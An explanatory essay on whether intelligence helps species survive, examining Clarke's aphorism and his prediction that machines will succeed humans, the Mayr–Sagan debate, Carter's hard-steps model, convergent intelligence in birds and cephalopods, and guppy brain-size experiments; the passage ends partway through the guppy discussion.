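# Does intelligence help a species survive, and will computers succeed humans?

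## The two claims and the evolutionary terms they use

Whether intelligence helps a species survive is an old question in evolutionary biology, and whether thinking machines will take over from humans is a newer one about technology. Short answers to both are attributed to Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008), the English science fiction writer who co-wrote the screenplay of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The first is that nobody has yet shown that intelligence helps its owners to survive. The second is that humans are a stage on the way to thinking machines, which will be humanity's successors.

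The two answers seem to conflict, because someone who doubts that intelligence helps a species survive has little apparent reason to expect more intelligent machines to outlast humans. Whether they really conflict depends on what "survive" and "succeed" mean. Much of the confusion starts with "survive", which people apply to individual animals, whole species and civilizations.

### Where the claims come from

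The sceptical claim is usually quoted as "It has yet to be proven that intelligence has any survival value." Quotosaurus, a quotation site, attributes the line to Arthur C. Clarke without giving a source. *Arthur Clarke citáty*, on the Slovak site citaty-slavnych.sk, cites page 208 of Bob Fenster's *Duh! The Stupid History of the Human Race*, a popular book from 2000. Today in Science History's *Arthur C. Clarke Quotes* calls the line "Clarke's Law of Evolution" and cites M. S. Thambirajah's *Psychological Basis of Psychiatry* (2005). That label looks doubtful because, according to the same page, Clarke decided to stop at three laws. None of these sites cites anything Clarke himself wrote or said, so the exact wording is unsourced. Fenster's book is the earliest dated printing that any of them cites.

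The idea behind it is certainly Clarke's. In *When Earthman and Alien Meet*, a magazine article of January 1968, Clarke wrote that learning that other civilizations had survived their own nuclear crises would help to dispel doubts about the survival value of intelligence. There was no definite proof, he wrote, that "too much brain, like too much armor" does not destroy the animals that have it. Clarke (1992) returned to the point in *Why is it so important to look for intelligent life*, arguing that the discovery of intelligent aliens would at least prove that reason has survival value, even if the evening news suggests otherwise.

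Clarke's 1968 version is much narrower than the aphorism. He was worried about *too much* brain, and he had nuclear war in mind. He also said only that proof was missing, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence does harm.

The prediction about machines is better documented. *Quote Origin* (O'Toole, 2026) transcribes a 1964 BBC-2 programme in which Clarke said of the descendants of the computers of his day, "They will start to think, and eventually they will completely outthink their makers." A post reproduced in Scroll.in's *What writer Arthur C Clarke predicted about artificial intelligence 59 years ago* (2023) dates the clip to 21 September 1964, and *The Listener* magazine printed a slightly different version that October. Clarke repeated the idea in a radio interview in 1968, the year of his article on aliens. In the clip that Benningfield (2017) quotes in *Arthur C. Clarke*, he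 said that organic beings "represent an intermediate stage". He gave his reason in the chapter of *Profiles of the Future* that Arsov (2025) transcribes in *Quotes*: a far faster "technological evolution" had taken over from biological evolution. The successor claim is that machines will replace humans as the dominant or most intelligent beings.

### Natural selection, fitness and adaptation

Both claims use terms from evolution. Natural selection happens when individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual has.

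Rock pocket mice live in the deserts of the American Southwest, some on pale rock and some on old black lava. Genes largely control the colour of their coats. Owls catch more of the mice that stand out against the ground, so pale mice on the lava leave fewer young than dark ones, and after enough generations nearly every mouse there is dark. On pale rock, where dark mice stand out, nearly every mouse is pale. The population changes because the better-hidden mice contribute more young to each generation, not because any individual mouse changes colour.

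The differences have to be heritable. A pale mouse that rolled in soot might escape the owls for a night, but its pups would still be pale. Learned knowledge isn't inherited either. What a crow has learned about opening rubbish bins is lost when it dies, unless another crow learned it by watching. But a crow can inherit a brain that learns more readily, and biologists mean inherited differences of that kind when they ask whether selection has acted on intelligence.

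Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring that a heritable type leaves, relative to rival types. "Expected" means averaged over chance events, since a well-camouflaged mouse can still die in a flood. "Relative" means compared with rivals, so a type that leaves three young on average will spread among rivals that leave two but dwindle among rivals that leave four. Staying alive adds to fitness only to the extent that it leads to offspring. A peacock's showy tail makes him easier to catch, but such tails persist because peahens mate more with the males that have them.

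An adaptation is a trait that a population has because the trait raised the fitness of its ancestors. The dark coat on the lava is an adaptation, but many useful abilities are not. Writing is only about five thousand years old, far too recent for the human brain to have evolved for reading, so reading must draw on abilities that spread for other reasons. This is even clearer for nuclear physics, because there were no reactors or warheads when selection acted on the brains of early humans.

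### Why evolution has no goal

Nobody does the choosing in natural selection, despite the name. New genetic variants arise from copying errors, regardless of what the animal needs. Which variants become common depends on how many young their carriers have left in the conditions they actually met. A variant's usefulness a thousand years from now does not help it spread today.

People find this hard to remember when they think about intelligence. A reader wrote to The NESS (2011), a sceptics' blog, with an appealing argument that clever cockroaches survive and pass on their clever genes, the next generation has to be cleverer still to survive, and so intelligence seems unavoidable given enough time. The argument works only if the cleverest cockroaches leave the most young in every generation. If at some point being slightly cleverer means leaving fewer young, selection stops pushing intelligence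 higher.

Evolution can also make an animal simpler. *The Virtue of Being Simple*, in Nautilus, gives the example of *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives as a parasite on crabs. The young animal searches for a good place to attach itself. The female then turns into something like a syringe and injects a mass of cells into the crab, leaving her brain and other parts behind. From then on she resembles a root system with reproductive organs. Her distant ancestors were free-living barnacles that kept their brains as adults. Calling this change degeneration assumes a ladder of progress that exists only in the human observer's mind. A brain uses energy and is of very little use to an animal that lives inside its food.

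The usual account of evolution holds that variation is random and has no direction. *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (World Economic Forum, 2016) questions this account, citing computer models that link evolution to the principles of learning. Even if the comparison is a good one, learning draws on what has already happened, so it could make a lineage better prepared for conditions like those of its past but would not give evolution a goal.

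### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps show how a longer life can go with lower fitness. Imagine an animal that breeds once and whose young take after a single parent. It comes in a plain type and a brainier type. The brainier type avoids more dangers but has fewer young, because its brain takes extra energy to build and run. Freiberger (2012) notes in *Does it pay to be clever?* that evolution tends to favour solutions that need few resources, and brains need a lot. Fitness here is the chance of surviving to breed multiplied by the number of young each survivor leaves.

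| Conditions | Type | Survive to breed | Young per survivor | Young per individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few predators | Plain | 50% | 4 | 2.0 |
| Few predators | Brainier | 60% | 3.2 | 1.92 |
| Many predators | Plain | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Many predators | Brainier | 45% | 3.2 | 1.44 |

With few predators, the brainier animals are more likely to reach breeding age but still have lower fitness, at 0.96 of their rivals' (1.92 divided by 2.0). This small disadvantage compounds over generations. If the two types start equally common, there are two plain animals for every brainier one after about 17 generations. Crowding will eventually stop both types from multiplying, but as long as it affects them equally, the ratio of brainier to plain animals keeps falling.

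With many predators, the result reverses. Both types do worse than before, but the plain type suffers more, so the ratio of brainier to plain animals grows by a fifth each generation and doubles in under four. The brains and their drawbacks are the same in both cases, so the reversal is due to the number of predators.

The plain type has 1.25 times as many young per survivor (4 divided by 3.2), so the brainier type leaves more young on average only where its chance of survival is more than 1.25 times as high. Its chance is 1.5 times as high where there are many predators, which is enough, but only 1.2 times as high where there are few. Whether intelligence is an advantage therefore depends on the environment and on what the intelligent type is compared with.

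Natural selection's lack of foresight matters here too. Suppose the quiet conditions last for several hundred generations and then the predators arrive. The brainier type would have thrived, but by then it has almost disappeared, because selection doesn't preserve a losing type in case it becomes useful later.

### Three questions inside "survival value"

"Survival value" can refer to at least three things, and Clarke's aphorism leaves open which one he meant.

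The narrowest question is whether intelligence helps an individual leave descendants. This is the question of fitness, and the table above is an imaginary answer to it. One paper in *Life In The Universe*, a NASA conference volume, treats whether increased intelligence favours survival and reproduction as a separate question from whether living things tend to become more complex and whether increased intelligence tends to lead on to cognition. Showing that intelligence increases fitness would not answer either of the other two questions.

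A type can spread within a species while leaving the whole species more exposed to extinction, so the spread of intelligence does not show that it helps a species survive. Suppose the imaginary animal faces many predators until every member is of the brainier type. A new disease then arrives that brains are no help against, and only 28% of the animals live to breed. A plain population would still have replaced itself, with 4 × 0.28, or 1.12 young per individual. The brainier population leaves 3.2 × 0.28, or about 0.9, and shrinks by a tenth each generation, so ten thousand animals would be gone in roughly 84 generations. This happens even though being brainier had benefited individuals at every step as the type spread. The example proves only that success for individuals does not guarantee safety for the species. Real brains might equally rescue a species by helping its members find new food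 when the old food fails.

People often infer that a species will last from the fact that it is thriving now. Counterbalance's *A Rare Intelligence?* argues that humans are successful nearly everywhere on the planet, so intelligence has survival value, and that this survival value "translates into staying power" through the sort of catastrophe that has wiped out most species. That may be true, but present numbers are evidence only about the present. Showing that intelligence gives a species staying power requires evidence about which species died out and which did not.

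Whether intelligence helps a technological civilization last is a separate question, and natural selection does little to answer it. Selection needs many rivals that reproduce and pass on their differences, and nobody has a population of civilizations to observe. The answer may also differ from the answer for the species, since a war or a collapse might end industrial society but leave scattered bands of humans alive. Clarke made this distinction at least once. In a 1974 newspaper interview, which Today in Science History reproduces, he feared that his might be the last lifetime lived in a technological society, because a people that had burned its accessible oil and coal and scattered its metals could not build another. The astronomer Carl Sagan addresses both parts of the problem in a passage included in the quotation collection *Evolution of Intelligence*. He says that intelligence confers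 enormous survival value "at least up to a point", and then its owners discover how to alter their world.

The aphorism is a different claim under each reading. If it is about individuals, a single well-measured case of cleverer animals leaving more young would refute it, because it includes the word "any". If it is about species, testing it requires a comparison across many lineages. If it is about civilizations, it is nearly impossible to test for now, because only one example is known and its history is unfinished. This last reading best fits what Clarke wrote in 1968 and 1992.

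### Intelligence, brain size, flexibility and technology

Intelligence here means the ability to learn and to solve new problems. Any such definition is a compromise, because intelligence is hard to measure and even to define, as Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* acknowledges. Researchers often record something easier instead, such as brain size, the variety of an animal's behaviour or the tools it makes. These measures can differ widely from one another, as a comparison of a bacterium, a crow and a human shows.

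The gut bacterium *E. coli* has no brain or nerve cells. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while the food around it is getting richer. This rule is enough to bring it to food. Its behaviour responds to the surroundings, but the rule is fixed. When an antibiotic kills nearly every cell in a dish and a few resistant survivors refill it, the population has overcome a new problem without any cell learning anything. Bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years this way. TalkOrigins' *CB928.1* (2003), an entry in an index of replies to creationist arguments, concludes that other life shows intelligence to be unnecessary for thriving. Intelligence may still be useful, just as wings help many species although others thrive without them.

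Brain size is an indirect measure of intelligence, even when corrected for body size. A crow's brain weighs around ten grams and a cow's more than four hundred, yet the crow is the one known to make tools. New Caledonian crows shape twigs into hooks and use them to pull grubs out of wood. The mismatch arises partly because large animals generally have large brains. Biologists therefore prefer relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. It also arises partly because birds pack their nerve cells more tightly than most mammals do. Clarke was careless about this in *Profiles of the Future*. In the text that Arsov transcribes, he credited whales and porpoises with brains "larger and potentially more powerful than ours", as if greater size implied greater power.

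Brain size matters to some extent. In *The Emergence of Intelligence* (1994), the neurophysiologist William Calvin compared four mammals by the size of their cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain mainly responsible for making new associations. He wrote that a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet, a monkey's a postcard and a rat's a stamp. Most people would guess the same order for intelligence, but Calvin thought a purely quantitative explanation incomplete.

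Behavioural flexibility, the range of things an animal can do and its readiness to change what it does, is closer to intelligence but still distinct from it. Calvin mentions a troop of monkeys in Japan that learned to wash the sand off their food by copying one inventive female. The whole troop became more flexible, though only she had solved the problem. In his *Scientific American* article, Calvin compares flexibility to luggage. Passengers with only a carry-on bag get to the taxis first, but those with a heavy suitcase are better prepared if the weather changes during the trip. Versatility can likewise be a burden to an animal while conditions are stable and an advantage when they change.

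Humans also have technology, which accumulates outside the brain. People thirty thousand years ago had brains as large as those of people today and, as far as anyone can tell, could learn just as well, but they had no metal, writing or engines. The stock of tools and knowledge that each generation inherits has grown since then. A claim about the dangers of nuclear weapons is therefore a claim about that stock and about the rare degree of intelligence that could start building it. In his exchange with Sagan, printed as Mayr and Sagan (1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr called that degree "high intelligence" and used its rarity as an argument.

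## Ernst Mayr's argument from the rarity of high intelligence, and Carl Sagan's reply

Anyone who thinks intelligence is useful has to explain why so few species have much of it. Ernst Mayr, one of the leading evolutionary biologists of the twentieth century, raised this problem in the title of a 1994 paper, *Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?* He returned to it in 1995 in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. The two disagreed about whether SETI, the search for radio signals from civilizations on other planets, could succeed, and much of their argument was about the history of life on Earth.

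Mayr started by observing that traits favoured by natural selection tend to evolve repeatedly. Eyes and bioluminescence, the ability to give off light, have each evolved independently scores of times, but intelligence high enough to found a civilization has evolved only once. He thought this was either because natural selection does not favour high intelligence or because high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

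High intelligence may be rare because selection does not favour it or because it is difficult to acquire. Only the first explanation implies that it has no survival value. If the second is right, high intelligence could still be a great advantage to any animal that has it. Mayr's own account of the history of life includes an example of something that evolved once and did very well. Cells with a nucleus arose about 1.8 billion years ago in what he called an "astonishing, unique event", and every animal, plant and fungus descends from them.

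Mayr offered little evidence that selection does not favour high intelligence. He observed that millions of species get along fine without it, but that does not make it useless. He said more about why it is hard to evolve. Brains use a great deal of energy. The human line split from the chimpanzee line about 5 million years ago, yet the big modern brain has existed for less than 300,000 years, or 6% of that time. He also cited a suggestion by S. Stanley that human ancestors first had to stop living in trees, because mothers needed free arms to carry babies that stayed helpless while their brains finished growing. Citing his 1994 paper, Mayr concluded that high intelligence seems to require a complex combination of rare, favourable circumstances. Either a lack of selection for high intelligence or the difficulty of evolving it would have supported his case against SETI, so he did not need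 to choose between them.

Selection might also favour intelligence only up to a point, or favour high intelligence only in unusual conditions. There may also have been too little time for high intelligence to evolve twice. Soon after its first appearance, even the most useful trait will have evolved only once. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years, which is enough time for eyes to evolve repeatedly.

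### Counting the species that failed

Mayr tried to convey how improbable high intelligence is by estimating how many species have failed to evolve it. He assumed that there are 30 million living species and that a species lasts 100,000 years on average. By his estimate, billions of species have existed since life began, "perhaps as many as 50 billion", and only one of them founded a civilization.

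Mayr's assumptions imply about 1.1 trillion species, some 23 times his figure of 50 billion. He dated life to about 3.8 billion years ago, which is 38,000 periods of 100,000 years, and 30 million species replaced 38,000 times comes to about 1.1 trillion. To reach 50 billion, the average number of species alive at any one time would have to be about 1.3 million. That may be reasonable, since Mayr said only simple cells existed for the first 2 billion years, but he did not mention adjusting for this. He did call his total a matter of speculation.

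The slip does not hurt his case, because one success among a trillion species looks even less likely than one among 50 billion. A more serious problem is that neither total counts independent trials. One throw of a die does not affect the next, but species inherit nearly everything about themselves from earlier species. There are hundreds of thousands of beetle species, all with an external skeleton and a tiny brain. If a body of that kind rules out high intelligence, the beetles amount to something like one failure, which Mayr counted hundreds of thousands of times. He also counted every plant and fungus, none of which has nerve cells.

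Mayr's total even includes humanity's own ancestors. At one species per 100,000 years, a line going back 3.8 billion years passes through about 38,000 species. Mayr counts all but the last as failures, although humans would not exist without them. Nearly all species had no chance of taking the last step to high intelligence, but a few may have had an appreciable one. A better denominator might be the number of separate lineages that already had large brains, a social life and some way of handling objects. Nobody knows that number, but it is probably closer to dozens than to billions.

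### Sagan's replies and Mayr's answers

Sagan agreed that evolution does not plan ahead, but he held that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and he saw an overall trend toward intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr answered that life on Earth refutes this. Bacteria, fungi and plants have not become smart, as they should have if being smart were better. Animals fall into at least 28 phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom, and he found intelligence in only one of them, the chordates, which include all the vertebrates. He doubted whether cephalopods, which include octopuses, are intelligent.

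When Mayr quoted Sagan's principle, he left out "other things being equal". The full principle is hard to dispute but predicts very little, because a bigger brain needs more energy and so other things are seldom equal. Mayr's shortened version implies that every kind of organism should be getting smarter, and he was right that this has not happened.

The trend in the fossil record is weak support as well. In Counterbalance's article, the SETI advocate Seth Shostak also cites this trend, pointing out that relative brain size has risen in several species over the past 100 million years. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, describes a trend that is weak, has exceptions and may be due to random drift. The earliest animals had no brains. Even if their descendants' brain sizes had changed at random, the largest brain on Earth would still have grown over time, because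 brain size cannot fall below zero.

Sagan also argued that many routes might lead to intelligence. Earlier sceptics had said that evolution would never repeat the exact series of accidents that produced humans. Sagan replied that an intelligent species need not resemble humans, and that many unlikely routes can add up to a good chance. If there were a thousand independent routes, each with one chance in a thousand, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. This is a good answer to the earlier sceptics, but Mayr's argument does not depend on a repeat of human evolution. His count would have included a civilization of crows or octopuses, and there has not been one.

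Sagan replied to Mayr's point about bacteria by arguing that bacteria and other single-celled organisms are humanity's ancestors, so some of their descendants did become smart. Mayr had judged what bacteria could become only by the bacteria alive today, and he never answered Sagan's objection directly.

Sagan's best-known objection is that Mayr's argument fails whether or not Earth is a fair guide to other planets. If it is, then there are many Earth-like worlds with many species, and at least one species on each will develop high intelligence well within the lifetime of its star, since Earth's sun has another 5 billion years to go. If nobody may generalize from one planet, then Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion cannot be applied to other worlds.

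Mayr answered that nobody has any evidence that other Earth-like planets have large numbers of species. He also said he had never denied that intelligent aliens might exist, only that SETI could find them. Sagan rightly took this as a concession, but his objection weakens Mayr's claims about evolution on Earth less. Earth is only one planet, but it has many lineages, and we would still have to explain why only one of them founded a civilization even if there were no other planets.

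Mayr and Sagan briefly discussed whether intelligence helps a civilization last. Sagan put the chance of a civilization-destroying asteroid or comet impact at about 1 in 2,000 per century. At that rate the chance over 10,000 years is roughly 5%, so most civilizations would never face the danger, but any that lasted for millions of years would need radar and a way to deflect the object. Sagan said that natural selection would therefore force long-lived civilizations to develop the technology of SETI. Mayr thought this unrealistic, and asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for electronic know-how. He was right that natural selection does not act on civilizations in this way, but a weaker form of Sagan's point holds. If only civilizations with such technology can last that long, then any very old civilization will have it, whether or not anything selected for it.

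### The observer selection effect and Carter's hard steps

Treating Earth as a typical planet is flawed, even for someone as willing to generalize as Sagan, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligent life had evolved. They would see such a planet whether intelligent life evolves on half of all Earth-like planets or on one in a trillion. Because of this bias, called an observer selection effect, the mere existence of humans is almost no evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve.

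The date humans appeared might be better evidence. In 1983 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter noticed that they arrived about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. As far as he could see, the pace of evolution has nothing to do with how fast a star burns its fuel. So if intelligence typically took far less than 10 billion years to evolve, humans should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. It would be an odd coincidence if the typical time matched the life of the Sun. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. It would then appear on very few planets, and on those it would have to appear before the star gave out, so a fairly late arrival would be unsurprising.

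Carter explained the long typical time by supposing that evolution had to pass through several "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) defines a hard step as one that would eventually happen given unlimited time but is improbable in the time available. His example is throwing two sixes in a row, which is almost certain to happen in three hundred throws but has only about a 24% chance of happening in a dozen.

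If a step takes much longer on average than the available time T, its chance of happening within a time t is roughly proportional to t. For n such steps in a row, the chances multiply, so the chance of completing them all within t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the rare planets that complete every step before the deadline, the share that has finished by time t is therefore about (t/T)ⁿ. Their average finishing time is about nT/(n + 1), which is half of T for one step and five sixths of T for five. The steps also tend to be evenly spaced, at intervals of about T/(n + 1).

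On planets that complete all the steps in time, the average time a step takes does not depend on its difficulty. One step might take a hundred times the available time on average and another a million times, but on the planets that complete both, the two take equally long on average. Planets where either step took much longer ran out of time before observers could evolve.

Carter first took T to be the Sun's whole life. Humans had used up about half of it, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later work indicated that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot in about a billion years, so five sixths of the time has already gone. This would also shorten Sagan's further 5 billion years of evolution. Carter therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, and favoured five if life began on Earth or six if it began on Mars. His candidates in the six-step version are the origin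 of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals, and humans with their very large brains. The gaps between the later steps range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, which are similar enough to fit the model.

Carter's model makes Mayr's "extraordinarily difficult" more precise, but it does not explain why the last step is hard. The necessary mutations might seldom occur together, or selection might usually eliminate animals that are partway there. The equations would be the same in both cases, so even if Carter is right about the number of steps, it remains an open question whether high intelligence helps a species survive.

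Several critics have attacked the premises of Carter's argument. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, a 2009 paper on astrobiology, reports P. A. Wilson's objection that Carter had no good reason to consider only three relations between the timescales of life and its star. The paper also sets out the assumption on which the rest of the argument depends, that these timescales are unrelated.

### The 2025 reassessment

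The most thorough challenge to that assumption is *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), by Mills, Macalady and colleagues, who study how life and the Earth's surface have changed together. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans arrived late because the planet was unfit for them for most of its history.

The main example is oxygen. The highest permanent human settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of the present level, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen stayed reliably near its present level only from about 400 million years ago, so people could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history, however easily they might have evolved. Microbes made the oxygen, so the timetable of life was tied to its environment, whereas Carter supposed the two were independent.

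Mills and colleagues also question whether a trait with only one known origin must have been unlikely to evolve. The first lineage to acquire the trait may take up the available living space and so prevent others from acquiring it. Or the trait may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no recognizable trace. Their example is an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Biologists long believed that the photosynthetic structures of plants and algae came from a single ancient event in which one cell took in a bacterium. *Paulinella* separately acquired photosynthesis in much the same way about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out long ago, nobody would know that photosynthesis had been acquired this way twice.

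The idea that a first arrival blocks the rest might apply to humans and Neanderthals. Humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, leaving one species with human-like intelligence instead of two, but researchers still dispute the cause. The two were also such close relatives that they probably inherited much of their intelligence from the same ancestors, so the Neanderthals are a poor example of human-like intelligence evolving a second time.

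Blocking also cannot explain why no species founded a civilization before humans did, since there was nobody to block it. Oxygen is also only a partial answer. It has been plentiful for 400 million years, and the big human brain has existed for less than a thousandth of that time. Low oxygen may explain the first nine tenths of the wait, but something else must explain the rest. The paper does not claim to have refuted Carter. It proposes testing its model by looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If the model is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on the older planets.

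### Crows, parrots, apes and octopuses

Mayr's count of one depends on how strictly he defined high intelligence. He knew that ravens, parrots, porpoises and monkeys show some intelligence, but he excluded them because none had founded a civilization. He applied a looser standard to eyes. The usual figure of about 40 separate origins covers image-forming eyes in general, and a count of eyes as sharp as an eagle's would be much lower. It would be fairer to compare eyes in general with intelligence in general.

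Birds are a better test than apes, which share too much recent ancestry with humans to help much with this comparison. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals, a lizardlike animal, lived about 320 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes ravens that plan ahead, crows that count and cockatoos that break into booby-trapped rubbish bins. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told the magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

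Some of this is hard to explain as instinct. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes work by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton on scrub-jays, members of the crow family that hide food and steal from one another. Jays that had stolen before moved their own food to a new place if another bird had watched them hide it, but jays that had never stolen did not. If moving food when watched were inborn, both groups should have done it.

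Birds and mammals might still have inherited the necessary brain circuits from their common ancestor. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that circuits in part of the bird forebrain resemble those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain involved in reasoning, and concluded that both came from that ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different regions, which suggested separate origins. Their followers disagreed for decades, with one side studying adult brains and the other embryos.

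In February 2025 the journal *Science* published studies that combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, information from the senses passes along a chain of neurons that receive it, combine it and send it on. The researchers labelled newly formed cells in chick embryos at three stages and checked where those cells ended up. They also recorded which genes were active in individual cells. In the part of the chick brain that Karten had studied, the receiving neurons formed first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The neurons came from different regions of the embryo. Those that excite other neurons had diverged between the species, although those that inhibit them were very similar. The researchers concluded that the circuits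 had evolved separately and become alike. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), one of the researchers, Marco Grillo, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

A second team, led from Heidelberg, also found similar circuits built from different cells. A third found that birds and mammals share some of the DNA that influences how these regions develop, so they did inherit part of the developmental process from a common ancestor. Specialists still disagree about how to describe the result. Quanta Magazine quotes one who thinks it vindicates Puelles and another who thinks it fits Karten's ideas better. They disagree partly because Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that circuits inherited from a common ancestor would still develop in the same way, which not all specialists accept.

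These studies also examine sensory circuits rather than intelligence. Geckos have such circuits too, but nobody has reported that they plan ahead. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a review, is more relevant because it lists four features that clever birds may need: many neurons in the brain areas that combine information, a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine to those areas, a region that resembles the mammalian prefrontal cortex, and a flexible working memory. According to the review, birds and mammals evolved all four convergently, meaning independently of each other.

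Octopuses are even more distant relatives, whose ancestors parted from those of vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. Their brains follow a different plan, yet they solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from aquarium tanks. *Time in mind* reports that cuttlefish, which are related to octopuses, can remember the context in which they learned what a signal meant and choose correctly when they meet the same signal later. These abilities make Mayr's "doubtfully" look too cautious now.

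Intelligence in the ordinary sense has evolved at least three times, in mammals, birds and cephalopods. Arold would add separate gains within the mammals, in elephants, whales and the capuchin monkeys of Central and South America. Mayr took repeated evolution as a sign that selection favours a trait, so by his own test selection has favoured moderate intelligence in several very different kinds of animal. Only the step from "some intelligence" to "high intelligence", which he himself called very big, remains unique.

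### Whether selection usually opposes high intelligence

Arold, a structural biologist, argues that this last step is not very difficult and that selection normally works against it. Arold defines human intelligence much as Mayr defined high intelligence, as the kind that makes an advanced technological society possible, and then argues by elimination, asking whether any obstacle is great enough to explain why only one species has it.

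High intelligence seems to be within evolution's reach. The human brain is more or less a scaled-up primate brain, and much of its size comes from prolonging the fast growth of the foetal brain into infancy. Changing the activity of a single gene in mice to a human-like pattern gave them a primate-like increase in the cells that produce neurons. Many animals use tools, live in complex societies or learn their calls from adults. Animals can also meet the energy needs of a larger brain in several ways, such as switching to richer food. Other changes that look at least as demanding have evolved. Powered flight arose several times, and the land-living ancestors of whales became fully aquatic. Arold reasons that if high intelligence is within reach and still almost never appears, it is probably a disadvantage under most conditions.

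This reasoning fails if each obstacle is small but together they are hard to overcome. Suppose that high intelligence requires six features, and that each occurs independently in one lineage out of 20. Only one lineage in 64 million would have all six. In reality, tool use, social learning and language probably encourage one another, so the true odds could be far better. Arold acknowledges that nobody yet knows which features are essential or how likely they are to occur together. But without knowing that likelihood, we cannot use elimination to rule out difficulty as the explanation.

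The direct evidence for a disadvantage is weak too. Capuchin monkeys are clever and quarrelsome, and fights with other capuchins are their main cause of death. Arold offers them only as an anecdotal illustration, and a count of deaths does not show that the cleverer monkeys leave fewer offspring. The high rate of mental illness in humans, which Arold puts at about one person in four, is also weak evidence. It may well result from having a complex brain, but a trait can do some harm and still be an advantage overall.

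Macaques on some Thai islands use stone tools to open shellfish, and have severely depleted the shellfish by doing so. If this continues, the tools may stop being useful and the monkeys may give them up. But the shortage affects every monkey, including any that never learned to use a stone. As long as some shellfish remain, a monkey that can open them is likely to eat better than one that cannot, so selection could go on favouring skilled monkeys even while their skill reduces the food supply for all of them.

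## What intelligence costs and returns to the individual

Arold argued that intelligence is usually a disadvantage, partly by pointing to quarrelsome monkeys. Biologists have tested the idea more directly by breeding fish for larger brains and flies for better learning, then recording what the animals lost. They have also tested the intelligence of wild birds and tracked which ones died.

### Where the costs come from

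Kawecki's review *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reports that an adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In infants, the share of energy can reach 50%. An adult who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest uses about 300 of them on the brain, even when not thinking hard.

An animal can get the energy for a larger brain by eating more, which usually means spending longer in places where predators can find it. It can also use less energy on something else, such as growth, immune defence or offspring. The best-known proposal of this kind is Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler's expensive-tissue hypothesis. The gut also uses a lot of energy, so a species might be able to support a larger brain if its gut shrank.

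Brains also take time to become useful, because an animal has to grow its brain and then gain experience. Calvin thinks that a long juvenile period helps, because young animals try out new behaviour in play while adults are busy feeding their young. But an animal that puts off breeding may die before it starts. If a fifth of the animals die each year, only 51% of those alive at the earlier breeding age survive a three-year delay. Young that need years of feeding also leave their parents less time and food for the next ones. Kawecki mentions the suggestion that human babies' large brains are a major reason why childbirth killed so many mothers and infants before modern medicine.

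Learning takes time and involves mistakes, whereas an animal born with an aversion to poisonous berries never has to taste one. But learning can solve problems that none of the animal's ancestors faced. Many birds start courting when the days lengthen at the end of winter. That response took many generations of selection to evolve, and it doesn't help with anything else. A bird can quickly learn to press a lever for food, however, even though there are no levers in the wild.

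### Guppies bred for larger brains

Comparing species is a poor way to measure these costs, because species differ in far more than their brains. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, avoided this problem by breeding for brain size within one species of small tropical fish. They couldn't weigh the brain of a live guppy, so they let each pair breed at least twice before killing the parents to weigh theirs. They founded three lines from the young of parents with large brains for their body size and three from the young of parents with small ones, choosing from the top and bottom fifth of 75 pairs each time. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

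The large-brained females did better at a task in which they had to tell two symbols from four to get food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts (about 20% smaller in males and 8% in females) and produced about 19% fewer young in their first brood. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, a later paper on the same lines of fish, found that large-brained females also grew more slowly for their first ten weeks. It found no sign that they made up for a smaller gut by digesting food more efficiently.

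These results fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis well, but Aiello herself told National Geographic that she was wary of extending them beyond guppies, because different species seem to make different trade-offs.

Researchers also disputed whether the larger brains made the fish better learners. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted it, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. More evidence came from *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (2014), in which large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females that repeatedly had to relearn which choice was rewarded, and found that brain size made no difference to how they approached the task. Larger brains seem to have improved some kinds of learning in guppies and not others.

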